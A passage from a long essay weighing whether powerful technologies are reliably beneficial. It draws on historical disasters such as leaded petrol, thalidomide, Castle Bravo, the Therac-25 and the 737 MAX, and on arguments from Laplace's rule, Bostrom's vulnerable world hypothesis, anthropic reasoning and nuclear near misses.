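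By that time cars in almost every country burned leaded fuel. Lead in airborne particles peaked at 100 to 2,600 times its natural level. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to the additive, as well as lower IQ and attention disorders in children. No one can identify most of these victims individually. Doctors could see a refinery worker's convulsions, but researchers needed large populations and good blood tests to detect that children had lost a few IQ points.

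Midgley's second product addressed a safety problem. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison a household if they leaked. In 1928 he and his colleagues proposed replacing them with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are neither flammable nor poisonous at ordinary concentrations. He demonstrated this to chemists by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

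CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they survive long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms, which attack the ozone that shields the ground from that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this mechanism in 1974, 46 years after Midgley's discovery and 30 years after his death. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production. The ozone layer has since begun to recover. Ozone loss lets through more of the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts, but scientists can only use models to estimate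 the number of additional cases.

Henderson accurately described the danger of leaded petrol within a few years of its introduction, but the people who could have acted preferred to wait for proof. When the inventor of leaded petrol developed CFCs in 1928, nobody gave a comparable warning, and no test of a refrigerant at the time would have included the upper atmosphere. Heeding the available experts might have prevented the harm from leaded petrol, but not the harm from CFCs.

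### Thalidomide

Thalidomide impressed doctors because it seemed so safe. The German company Chemie Grünenthal synthesised it in 1954, when people commonly took barbiturates to sleep and could die of an overdose. Animals mostly survived even high doses of thalidomide. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the company extrapolated these results to humans, and in 1956 it printed leaflets that recommended the drug for complaints ranging from anxiety to tuberculosis and advocated its use in pregnancy. The drug reached more than 46 countries. Advertisements in some of them described it as "free from untoward side effects", according to *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia*.

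Many pregnant women took thalidomide for morning sickness. In early pregnancy, the drug can stop a child's arms and legs from forming properly and damage the ears, eyes and internal organs. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* reports that routine tests on rodents had shown no sign of this. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* notes that nobody had screened the drug in humans before regulators approved it. Screening a few hundred adults would probably not have helped much, because unborn children were most at risk.

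Warnings about thalidomide accumulated slowly. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case of malformed limbs to 1956, and more reports of malformed newborns appeared in 1959. The same article describes a later letter to the *British Medical Journal* from the physician Leslie Florence, who reported numbness, cramps and unsteadiness in patients who had taken the drug for months. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports that two doctors working independently, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, connected the malformations with the drug only in late 1961. The manufacturer withdrew it in Germany that November.

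Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, estimates that thalidomide caused malformations in over 10,000 children and calls this the biggest man-made medical disaster ever. The true figure is unknown, as is the number of miscarriages. The United States largely escaped because its drug regulator had not approved thalidomide. According to *Thalidomide-Revisited*, this was because of nerve damage reported in adults, so concern about a less serious side effect helped prevent birth defects.

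Doctors now use thalidomide against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, and against complications of leprosy. Someone could argue that its good effects may eventually outweigh the damage. The molecule is the same, but doctors now know whom it harms and can restrict who takes it. Even so, Vargesson reports a new generation of children harmed by the drug in Brazil.

### The Castle Bravo test

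On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. An earlier American device had used liquid fuel that needed a refrigeration plant. The new bomb used a dry solid, lithium deuteride, which made it much more practical to build a hydrogen bomb that aircraft could carry. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (equivalent to 6 to 7 million tons of TNT), and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the bombs dropped on Japan.

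Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It reached 239 people on inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands, 28 American servicemen at a weather station and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year. Many of the islanders developed thyroid disease in the following decades. The test's planners intended to destroy only their own equipment and part of a reef. A bomb of the predicted size would also have spread fallout, and the wind affected where it went, but the extra energy made the fallout worse.

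Most accounts, including Brookings's, blame a nuclear reaction that the designers overlooked. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers counted on lithium-6 and supposedly treated the more common isotope, lithium-7, as nearly useless, although a fast enough neutron can make it yield tritium too. The story is plausible because physicists knew little about the lithium-7 reaction. Their published estimate of how readily it occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

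Bates and Chadwick (2024) nevertheless conclude in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is false. They work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. When they and their colleagues simulated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. At their request, the rival weapons laboratory at Livermore checked with its own codes and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but few documents survive, and they think the real reason may never be fully understood. Outsiders can't easily repeat such calculations because the designs are secret, but similar results from two laboratories with separate codes are still better evidence than a story repeated from book to book.

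Some of the best-qualified physicists in the world were wrong by a factor of two or more, and 70 years later their successors still can't say exactly why. This is more troubling than if the designers had missed one reaction, which their successors could have added to the calculation.

Bravo is also relevant to the decoupling claim. If experts underestimate the force of a quarry charge by a factor of 2.5, the mistake might break some windows. For Bravo, they expected 6 megatons and got 15, and the extra 9 megatons equaled about 600 Hiroshima bombs. So unless experts' predictions become more accurate as their devices become more powerful, the same relative error will release more unexpected energy.

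### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Some engineers and sociologists think that certain machines are dangerous because of how their parts interact, even when every part is well made. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of this kind after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties that the theory uses. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that no one could have foreseen or prevented. He called this a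 normal accident because such a system can be expected to produce one, even if only rarely.

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Pressure rose in one part of the system while it fell in the reactor core. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the part where pressure was rising, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Perrow pointed out in his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* that the operators did what at least some experts had told them to do, and that even the reactor builder's specialists at the site found the event incomprehensible. The accident released little radiation, and by most assessments it killed nobody.

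Perrow knew of evidence that seems to count against his argument. In September 1977 a nearly identical fault had occurred at a plant in Ohio, where operators also cut back the cooling water. That reactor was running at about 9 per cent of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo went from office to office for months until a manager, asked about it at a water cooler, replied vaguely that everything was fine. More than a year after the engineer wrote the memo, the operators in Pennsylvania made the same mistake.

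Perrow argued that the memo had low priority at the time and looked important only afterwards, though most readers would blame management. American plants were sending their regulator about 2,000 reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, disagrees. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he argues that management failures, above all in communicating information, readily explain even this accident, which was Perrow's model case. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he adds that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are too vague to settle which ones. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes a position between Perrow's and Hopkins's, in which the complexity was real but the organisation had got used to coping with it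 badly. It describes years of small anomalies at the plant that staff handled with improvised workarounds until the workarounds became standard practice.

Perrow later narrowed the theory a great deal. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he wrote that in a normal accident everyone tries very hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. By that standard, he said, Chernobyl, Fukushima and the gas leak that killed thousands in Bhopal, India, were not normal accidents. He attributed all three to management failures that complexity and coupling made worse. In 1984 he had correctly predicted a nuclear disaster within a decade, but by his own account its cause was not the one in his theory.

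Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They say he considered only one remedy, adding backup devices, which does make a system more complex. In 1966, for example, a piece of metal that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also simplify a design or separate its parts, as air traffic controllers do by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. Designers choose complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more, and do it more efficiently, so greater capability can bring greater risk. However, Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals.

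### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It was more compact and versatile than its predecessor, the Therac-20, and could treat both shallow and deep tumours. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented a dangerous beam. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection, which a single programmer had written over several years.

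Eleven hospitals and clinics installed the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what the manufacturer did after each accident.

| Overdose | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the fault he suspected was not possible |
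| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Blamed a small switch, modified it and told users that safety had improved |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Wrote that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no other incidents |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | Said the same again, and suggested an electrical problem at the hospital |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Reported the accident to the US regulator after the discovery of a software fault |
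| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | Announced further changes to the machine |

Part of the trouble was a *race condition*. Several parts of the program could read and change the same stored values at once, so the result depended on the order in which they did so. Such a fault may appear only when an operator types a certain sequence at a certain speed, so ordinary testing easily misses it. This looks like the unforeseen interaction that Perrow described, and Leveson and Turner say that most accidents come from complex interactions among many components and activities.

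AECL's conduct fits Hopkins's explanation better. In its 1983 safety analysis, the company left out software errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justification. The Therac-20 contained one of the same software errors, but its interlocks stopped the error from hurting anybody. AECL could therefore have prevented at least some of the overdoses with interlocks it already knew how to build.

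Better programming alone would not have made the Therac-25 safe. AECL fixed faults as they came to light, but the accidents continued. Leveson and Turner conclude that in complex software "there will always be another bug", and they recommend designing the whole machine so that a software error can't kill anyone. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, gives the US Navy's submarines as an example of what such discipline can achieve. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average until 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme that accepts only verifiable evidence. In the next 54 years, it lost none of the submarines in the programme. Nuclear submarines are surely complex and tightly coupled, so this record counts against the view that accidents in such systems can't be prevented.

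### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to burn less fuel than earlier 737s and to require little new pilot training. It quickly became the company's best-selling jet. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing removed references to MCAS from the material it gave pilots.

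On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration soon afterwards estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 more. In both accidents a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system, which repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

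Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked whether the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were a failure of technology or of management. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both. It cited faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, and it called the deaths preventable. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee concluded that the rules themselves were flawed, since an aircraft that satisfied them had crashed twice in less than five months.

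Perrow's theory explains little of this. A single bad sensor could make MCAS fail, a weakness engineers know how to look for. The pilots could not understand in time what was happening, largely because nobody had told them about MCAS. Ordinary management failure better explains both the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX accidents, though complexity made the mistakes easier to make and harder to notice.

Perrow (2011) has one good reply, which is that after any accident an investigator can find a regulator or manager who failed, because nobody is perfect. After Bhopal, American inspectors approved a sister plant in West Virginia. Nine months later a similar leak there put about 135 people in hospital, and the inspectors returned and found "an accident waiting to happen". Such hindsight makes management failure look like a complete explanation even when it isn't.

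The outcome of this argument may not matter much for judging danger. If management failures cause most disasters, a powerful machine is safe only while its managers stay honest and careful under commercial pressure, and its buyers usually can't check whether they do.

### What the cases prove

Leaded petrol is the clearest exception to the "always" in the guarantee claim. Midgley found the additive through years of systematic research, so it was sophisticated for its time. It benefited drivers by preventing engine knock, but engineers already knew that alcohol did the same, and refiners later raised the quality of petrol without lead. Leaded petrol caused millions of early deaths for a benefit that other methods could have supplied. Chlorine gas is a second exception if one counts it separately from the rest of chemistry. The remaining cases are weaker counterexamples. CFCs made refrigerators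 safer for decades, and the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX were defective models from families of machines that have served people well.

The cases also show that good intentions are not enough to prevent harm. Grünenthal did not want to injure children, and Midgley was trying to protect families from poisonous refrigerants. Some of the harm came from negligence and could have been avoided with more care. But nobody at the time knew enough to foresee the damage from CFCs, or perhaps the yield of Castle Bravo.

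These cases do not show that powerful technologies in general are dangerous. One of them, thalidomide, was a sleeping pill that its makers admired for its mildness. More important, every case was chosen because it went wrong. Suppose the past two centuries produced 10,000 notable technologies. If one in ten did more harm than good, there would be 1,000 bad examples to choose from, and if one in a hundred did, there would still be 100. Either number is enough to fill a chapter, so readers could not tell from the chapter which rate was correct.

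Measuring how often technologies go badly requires a list drawn up without regard to how they turned out. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that safety research should use accident rates for a given activity over a common period of operation. Researchers had praised aircraft carriers as models of reliability, yet the accident rate for landing on them is high compared with many other risky activities. Passenger aviation is very safe overall despite the 737 MAX crashes. An optimist who lists vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution can't show how often technologies go well, because she chose her examples for their success.

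## The argument from technology's good record

Defenders of technology can avoid hand-picking examples by using worldwide figures. World life expectancy was a little over 30 years in 1900 and is about 73 now. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than four in a hundred do. About three-quarters of humanity lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and about a tenth does now by the World Bank's line of $3 a day. The oldest figures are rough reconstructions, and the 1820 poverty estimate uses a different method from the modern one, but no plausible correction would reverse these trends.

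The track-record argument is strong because these totals already include the victims of leaded petrol, poison gas and the atomic bomb. The past two centuries brought thousands of new technologies, some of them very harmful, and people still ended up living longer and less poor. Anyone who predicted in 1826 or 1926 that technology as a whole would benefit people would have been right, so the next powerful technology will probably be good for us too. Technology doesn't deserve all the credit, since vaccines need people to deliver them, but the next technology will also arrive in societies with clinics and schools.

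Life expectancy figures reflect only deaths that happened, so they are good evidence about ordinary harm but much poorer evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Because no nuclear war happened in 1983, world life expectancy that year would have been the same whether the chance of one had been one in ten or one in a million.

### Predictions of disaster that failed

Optimists also point to the pessimists' record. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to exhaust the planet's resources and drive up their prices. The economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to keep prices down, and he let Ehrlich choose the materials for a bet. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the winner the change in the metals' total value after inflation. By 1990 all five metals were cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque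 for $576.

The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that each man would have won about half the time if they had bet on each metal separately in every decade since 1900. Ehrlich would have won a bet on the whole basket in about 62 per cent of the ten-year periods that began between 1900 and 1998. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analyses the bet as if Simon had sold Ehrlich's metals short, a trade that can pay off or fail depending on the dates. The result of a longer bet also depends on the dates. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start.

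There is better evidence for Simon's view than his winning the bet with Ehrlich. According to Our World in Data, the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, and their prices show no clear trend. The mass famines Ehrlich predicted didn't happen either. But this evidence is about whether people will run out of resources. People can use the same ingenuity that helps them find new ore to invent new weapons, and the price of tungsten doesn't measure how dangerous those weapons are.

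Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026) makes a wider version of the argument. It lists the ways people have expected industrial technology to end civilisation: nuclear war, pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation has survived, and the essay concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". It traces the fear to the years after the First World War. In the 1860s, the worry that Britain would run out of coal hardly spread beyond intellectuals, but by the 1920s nearly every Western commentator feared that the next war's weapons would destroy civilisation.

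Those commentators were wrong about the end of civilisation but right about much else. They expected weapons to become far more destructive, which happened within a generation, and some of them foresaw the bombing of cities, as Palladium acknowledges. The list also mixes failed predictions, such as worldwide starvation, with ones that could still come true, such as nuclear war, since the weapons still exist. Some warnings look false in hindsight because people acted on them, as governments did when they cut CFC production.

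Suppose a newspaper predicts the end of civilisation every year, whatever the facts. Its next prediction is worthless as a warning, because it would have appeared anyway, but the newspaper's bad record doesn't make anybody safe. Readers still have to examine the reasons for each prediction, as Palladium itself says. Moreover, no record of past predictions could include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it.

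### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to turn a clean record into a probability. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and we knew nothing about its probability beforehand, the chance that it happens next time is:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Suppose history contains 98 major technologies and none of them caused a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that wrecked civilisation. Then *s* is 0 and *n* is 98, so the chance that the next technology will cause a catastrophe is 1/100.

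The chance of at least one catastrophe is much higher over the next 50 technologies, at about 34 per cent. The chance that the first of them is harmless is 99/100. If it is, the record grows to 99 and the chance for the second is 100/101, then 101/102 for the third, and so on up to 148/149. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 99/149, or about a 66 per cent chance that all 50 are harmless.

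It is unclear how to count technologies, since the steam engine could be one technology or a hundred. The choice greatly affects the chance that the next technology is catastrophic, but has little effect on the chance of a catastrophe over a long period. That depends on how much new technology is coming compared with how much has already arrived. If we divide everything ten times as finely, 98 past technologies become 980 and the next 50 become 500. The chance that the next one is catastrophic falls to about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among the 500 is 500/1,481, which is still about 34 per cent.

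A better objection for the optimist is that Laplace's rule starts by treating every rate of catastrophe from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. It would therefore have given the first technology a 50 per cent chance of wrecking civilisation, which would have been an unreasonable estimate for the plough. Suppose we instead start as confident as if we had already seen 900 other technologies prove harmless. The chance of catastrophe falls to 1 in 1,000 for the next technology and to about 5 per cent over the next 50 combined. This may well be a more reasonable starting point, but most of the reassurance then comes from that assumption and only a little from the 98 technologies.

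### Whether technologies are alike

Every version of this calculation treats technologies as draws from the same source, so the safety of the bicycle counts as evidence about the hydrogen bomb. We have good reason to doubt this assumption, because the bicycle could not have destroyed civilisation however badly people had used it.

*Existential Risks*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that humanity probably faced no significant risk of extinction before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a comet or asteroid impact. It describes the first atomic bomb test as the first human-made risk of this kind. If this is right, most of our 98 technologies could never have caused such a catastrophe. Suppose that only eight could have. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/10 chance of catastrophe for the next technology of that kind, ten times the earlier figure, from the same historical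 record.

There is no agreed way to choose which past events to compare with a new one. This is called the *reference class* problem. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) collected several sets of past events that an AI takeover might resemble and estimated a probability from them. He says that combining them required a number of decisions about the data, and he doesn't recommend treating his estimates as final. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that such estimates are so difficult because anything that could end humanity is either very rare in history or unprecedented.

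The difference between past and future could also favour the optimist. Engineers and regulators have learned a great deal about safety, so an average over two centuries might underestimate how safe a new technology will be. But an optimist who argues this is no longer relying on the record alone. She is claiming to know why past technologies turned out well, and anyone can ask whether the same causes will apply to the next one.

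### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity has not drawn one yet. Bostrom agrees with the optimists that the effect of the balls so far has been "overwhelmingly positive", but he attributes the absence of a black one to luck.

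A long run of white balls is strong evidence that black balls are not common, but very weak evidence that the urn contains none. If a tenth of the balls were black, the chance of drawing 98 without a black one would be about 1 in 30,000. If one ball in 10,000 were black, the chance would be 99 per cent. If none were black, it would be 100 per cent, so 98 white balls hardly help us tell an urn with no black balls from one with a single black ball in 10,000.

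Bostrom's favourite example begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

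Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have the usual wide range of motives, so a few would destroy everything if they could. By "devastation" he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

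| Type | What leads to devastation | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain an incentive to cause mass destruction | A world where whoever launches nuclear missiles first is safe from retaliation |
| 2b | A great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | A climate that warms by 15 or 20 °C where ours would warm by 3 °C |
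| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users go ahead believing it is worth the risk | A physics experiment that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter |

Only Type 1 requires someone who wants a catastrophe. The generals in Type 2a may be afraid of being hit first, and the drivers in Type 2b want to get to work. Bostrom illustrates Type 0 with two calculations. Before the first atomic test, scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Later, the designers of the Castle Bravo test badly miscalculated its yield. He says we were fortunate that the mistake was in the later calculation.

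Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and says only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. That is enough to answer the guarantee claim, and a good record can't refute it, because a black ball may lie deeper in the urn than anyone has reached. But it ought to bother his supporters that no amount of good experience would refute the hypothesis either.

### Replies to Bostrom

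In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) asked for data to support the claim, made by many people in the technology industry, that guns, germs, planes and computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

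This is a good reason to doubt that the world is already sliding towards Type 1, but a weaker reason to doubt that a black ball exists, because Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb would have appeared suddenly, without a trend beforehand. Hanson also warns against basing policy on extreme cases. For every unlikely disaster that would justify more government, someone can imagine another that would justify less, and it is hard to weigh the two.

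*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technological development will continue. The first point is true, but a few people are enough if the technology is sufficiently destructive. Bostrom calculates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether such a technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could range over several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a change of less than a third of one power of ten, so it makes a difference in only a few of these cases. On the second point, Bostrom agrees that societies can avoid particular lines of research, and he recommends slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up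 protective ones. He thinks stopping all invention would be unrealistic and itself disastrous.

Bostrom's proposed remedies have drawn the most heated replies. He argues that a general defence against Type 1 would require policing good enough to intercept nearly every attempt at mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag". Software would monitor its cameras and microphones in real time. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. For Type 2a he wants a global authority able to restrain states. He argues that governments could not build the surveillance system in the few days between a dangerous discovery and its first use, so they might have to prepare it in advance.

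*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another forum essay, answers that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient. Good enough vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic, and a government with total surveillance might use it for something other than preventing one. A commenter replied that the essay exaggerated what Bostrom recommends. Bostrom's text partly supports the commenter. He declines to judge whether the benefits of surveillance and world government outweigh the harm, and he warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress for good. But he also says he will discuss the drawbacks very little, and his paper appeared in a journal that policymakers read, with a summary of policy implications at the front.

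Someone can reject the freedom tag, a wearable surveillance device, and still accept the urn analogy. Whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, depends on physics, biology and human motives, not on how frightening the remedy is.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

Bostrom's remark that we have been lucky raises a problem about evidence, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate the risk of such events from their past frequency will systematically underestimate it. The shadow is the set of histories that left no one to observe them.

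Suppose there were 1,000 safe worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones, and each dangerous world had a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed during its first century of advanced technology. At the end of the century, all the safe worlds and about 500 of the dangerous ones would remain. Historians in the surviving dangerous worlds would look back on a century without a catastrophe, just as historians in the safe worlds would, and optimists in both could cite the clean record.

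The record is still evidence of safety, even though no survivor could have seen a different one. Before the century began, a world picked at random had a 1 in 2 chance of being dangerous. Among the survivors, only 500 in 1,500 are dangerous, or 1 in 3, because dangerous worlds are less likely to survive. One century is therefore weak evidence, but the evidence grows stronger with time. If the dangerous worlds face the same 50 per cent chance of survival in each of ten centuries, only about one of them will remain alongside the 1,000 safe ones, so ten centuries of survival are very strong evidence of safety.

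In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) defends this conclusion in detail. In an example he considers, a supervolcano has a 50 per cent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption. Of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption in a given period and 5 survive one, so only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 1 in 11, have seen an eruption. The true rate is 1 in 2, so survivors appear to underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

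Thomas accepts the arithmetic but objects that it describes what survivors in a very dangerous world would see, when we want to know what kind of world we are probably in, given what we see. A world with a true rate of 1 in 2 has only about a 6 in a million chance of lasting 20 periods, whereas a world with a true rate of 1 in 11 has about an 18 per cent chance. Long survival is therefore strong evidence against the more dangerous world. This exactly offsets the bias in what survivors see, so with a long enough history their best estimate is the rate they observe.

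He adds a Martian called Jill, who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so her own survival can't bias her, and she would take a long history without a fatal eruption as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack, who is on Earth and has the same historical record, should reach the same conclusion, because being Jack rather than Jill gives him no evidence about volcanoes. He admits that the argument relies on a disputed view of how people should reason about their own place in the world, but that view seems more plausible than the alternative, on which we would learn nothing from having survived.

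The optimist may count survival in technology's favour, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the danger has lasted. For a technology that arrived last year, survival so far is almost no evidence of safety. Our species has survived about 200,000 years of volcanoes and asteroids, which makes a high natural extinction rate very improbable. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have faced each other with nuclear weapons only since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would be about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would be 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year, 93 per cent. The record therefore counts heavily against a rate of 5 per cent, but it makes 0.1 per cent only about twice as credible as 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent rate would still bring a better than even chance of war in the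 next 77 years.

### Nuclear near misses

Survivors can also examine catastrophes that nearly happened. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for confirmation from ground radar, so nobody can say how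 close the world came to war.

The two alarms support somewhat different conclusions. In 1979 a separate set of sensors exposed the mistake, as a well-designed system should. In 1983 much depended on one man's judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine. Historians have found many more such incidents in archives opened since the Cold War. Bostrom notes that they still dispute how close the world came to nuclear war, and that some of them think luck played a large part in avoiding it.

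Near misses give us a second way to estimate the risk, but the estimate depends on the chance that each would have led to war. If there were ten serious incidents and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one war was about 10 per cent. If each had a 10 per cent chance, it was about 65 per cent. The absence of war favours the lower estimate, but by less than three to one. To do better, we would have to study what kept each incident from leading to war and whether it would work again.

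## Whether more technology repairs the harm

Someone can admit that technologies sometimes do great harm and still expect new inventions to repair it. Andreessen makes this claim without exceptions, but none of the problems he lists in support of it, such as starvation, darkness and pandemics, began with a modern invention. Apart from some remarks on pollution and carbon emissions, he gives no examples of technology repairing harm that technology caused.

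The physicist David Deutsch, one of Andreessen's patron saints, gives the claim a philosophical basis. He told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge", and that reason and science can supply it. He thinks only the laws of physics limit what people can learn to do, so if we lack a cure that is physically possible, it is because we haven't found out how to make it.

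In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch writes that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". The words "in time" matter because a civilisation that died of a plague a year before it would have found the cure would still fit his principle. He says that optimism is a way of explaining failure, not of predicting success, so his principle is much weaker than Andreessen's promise.

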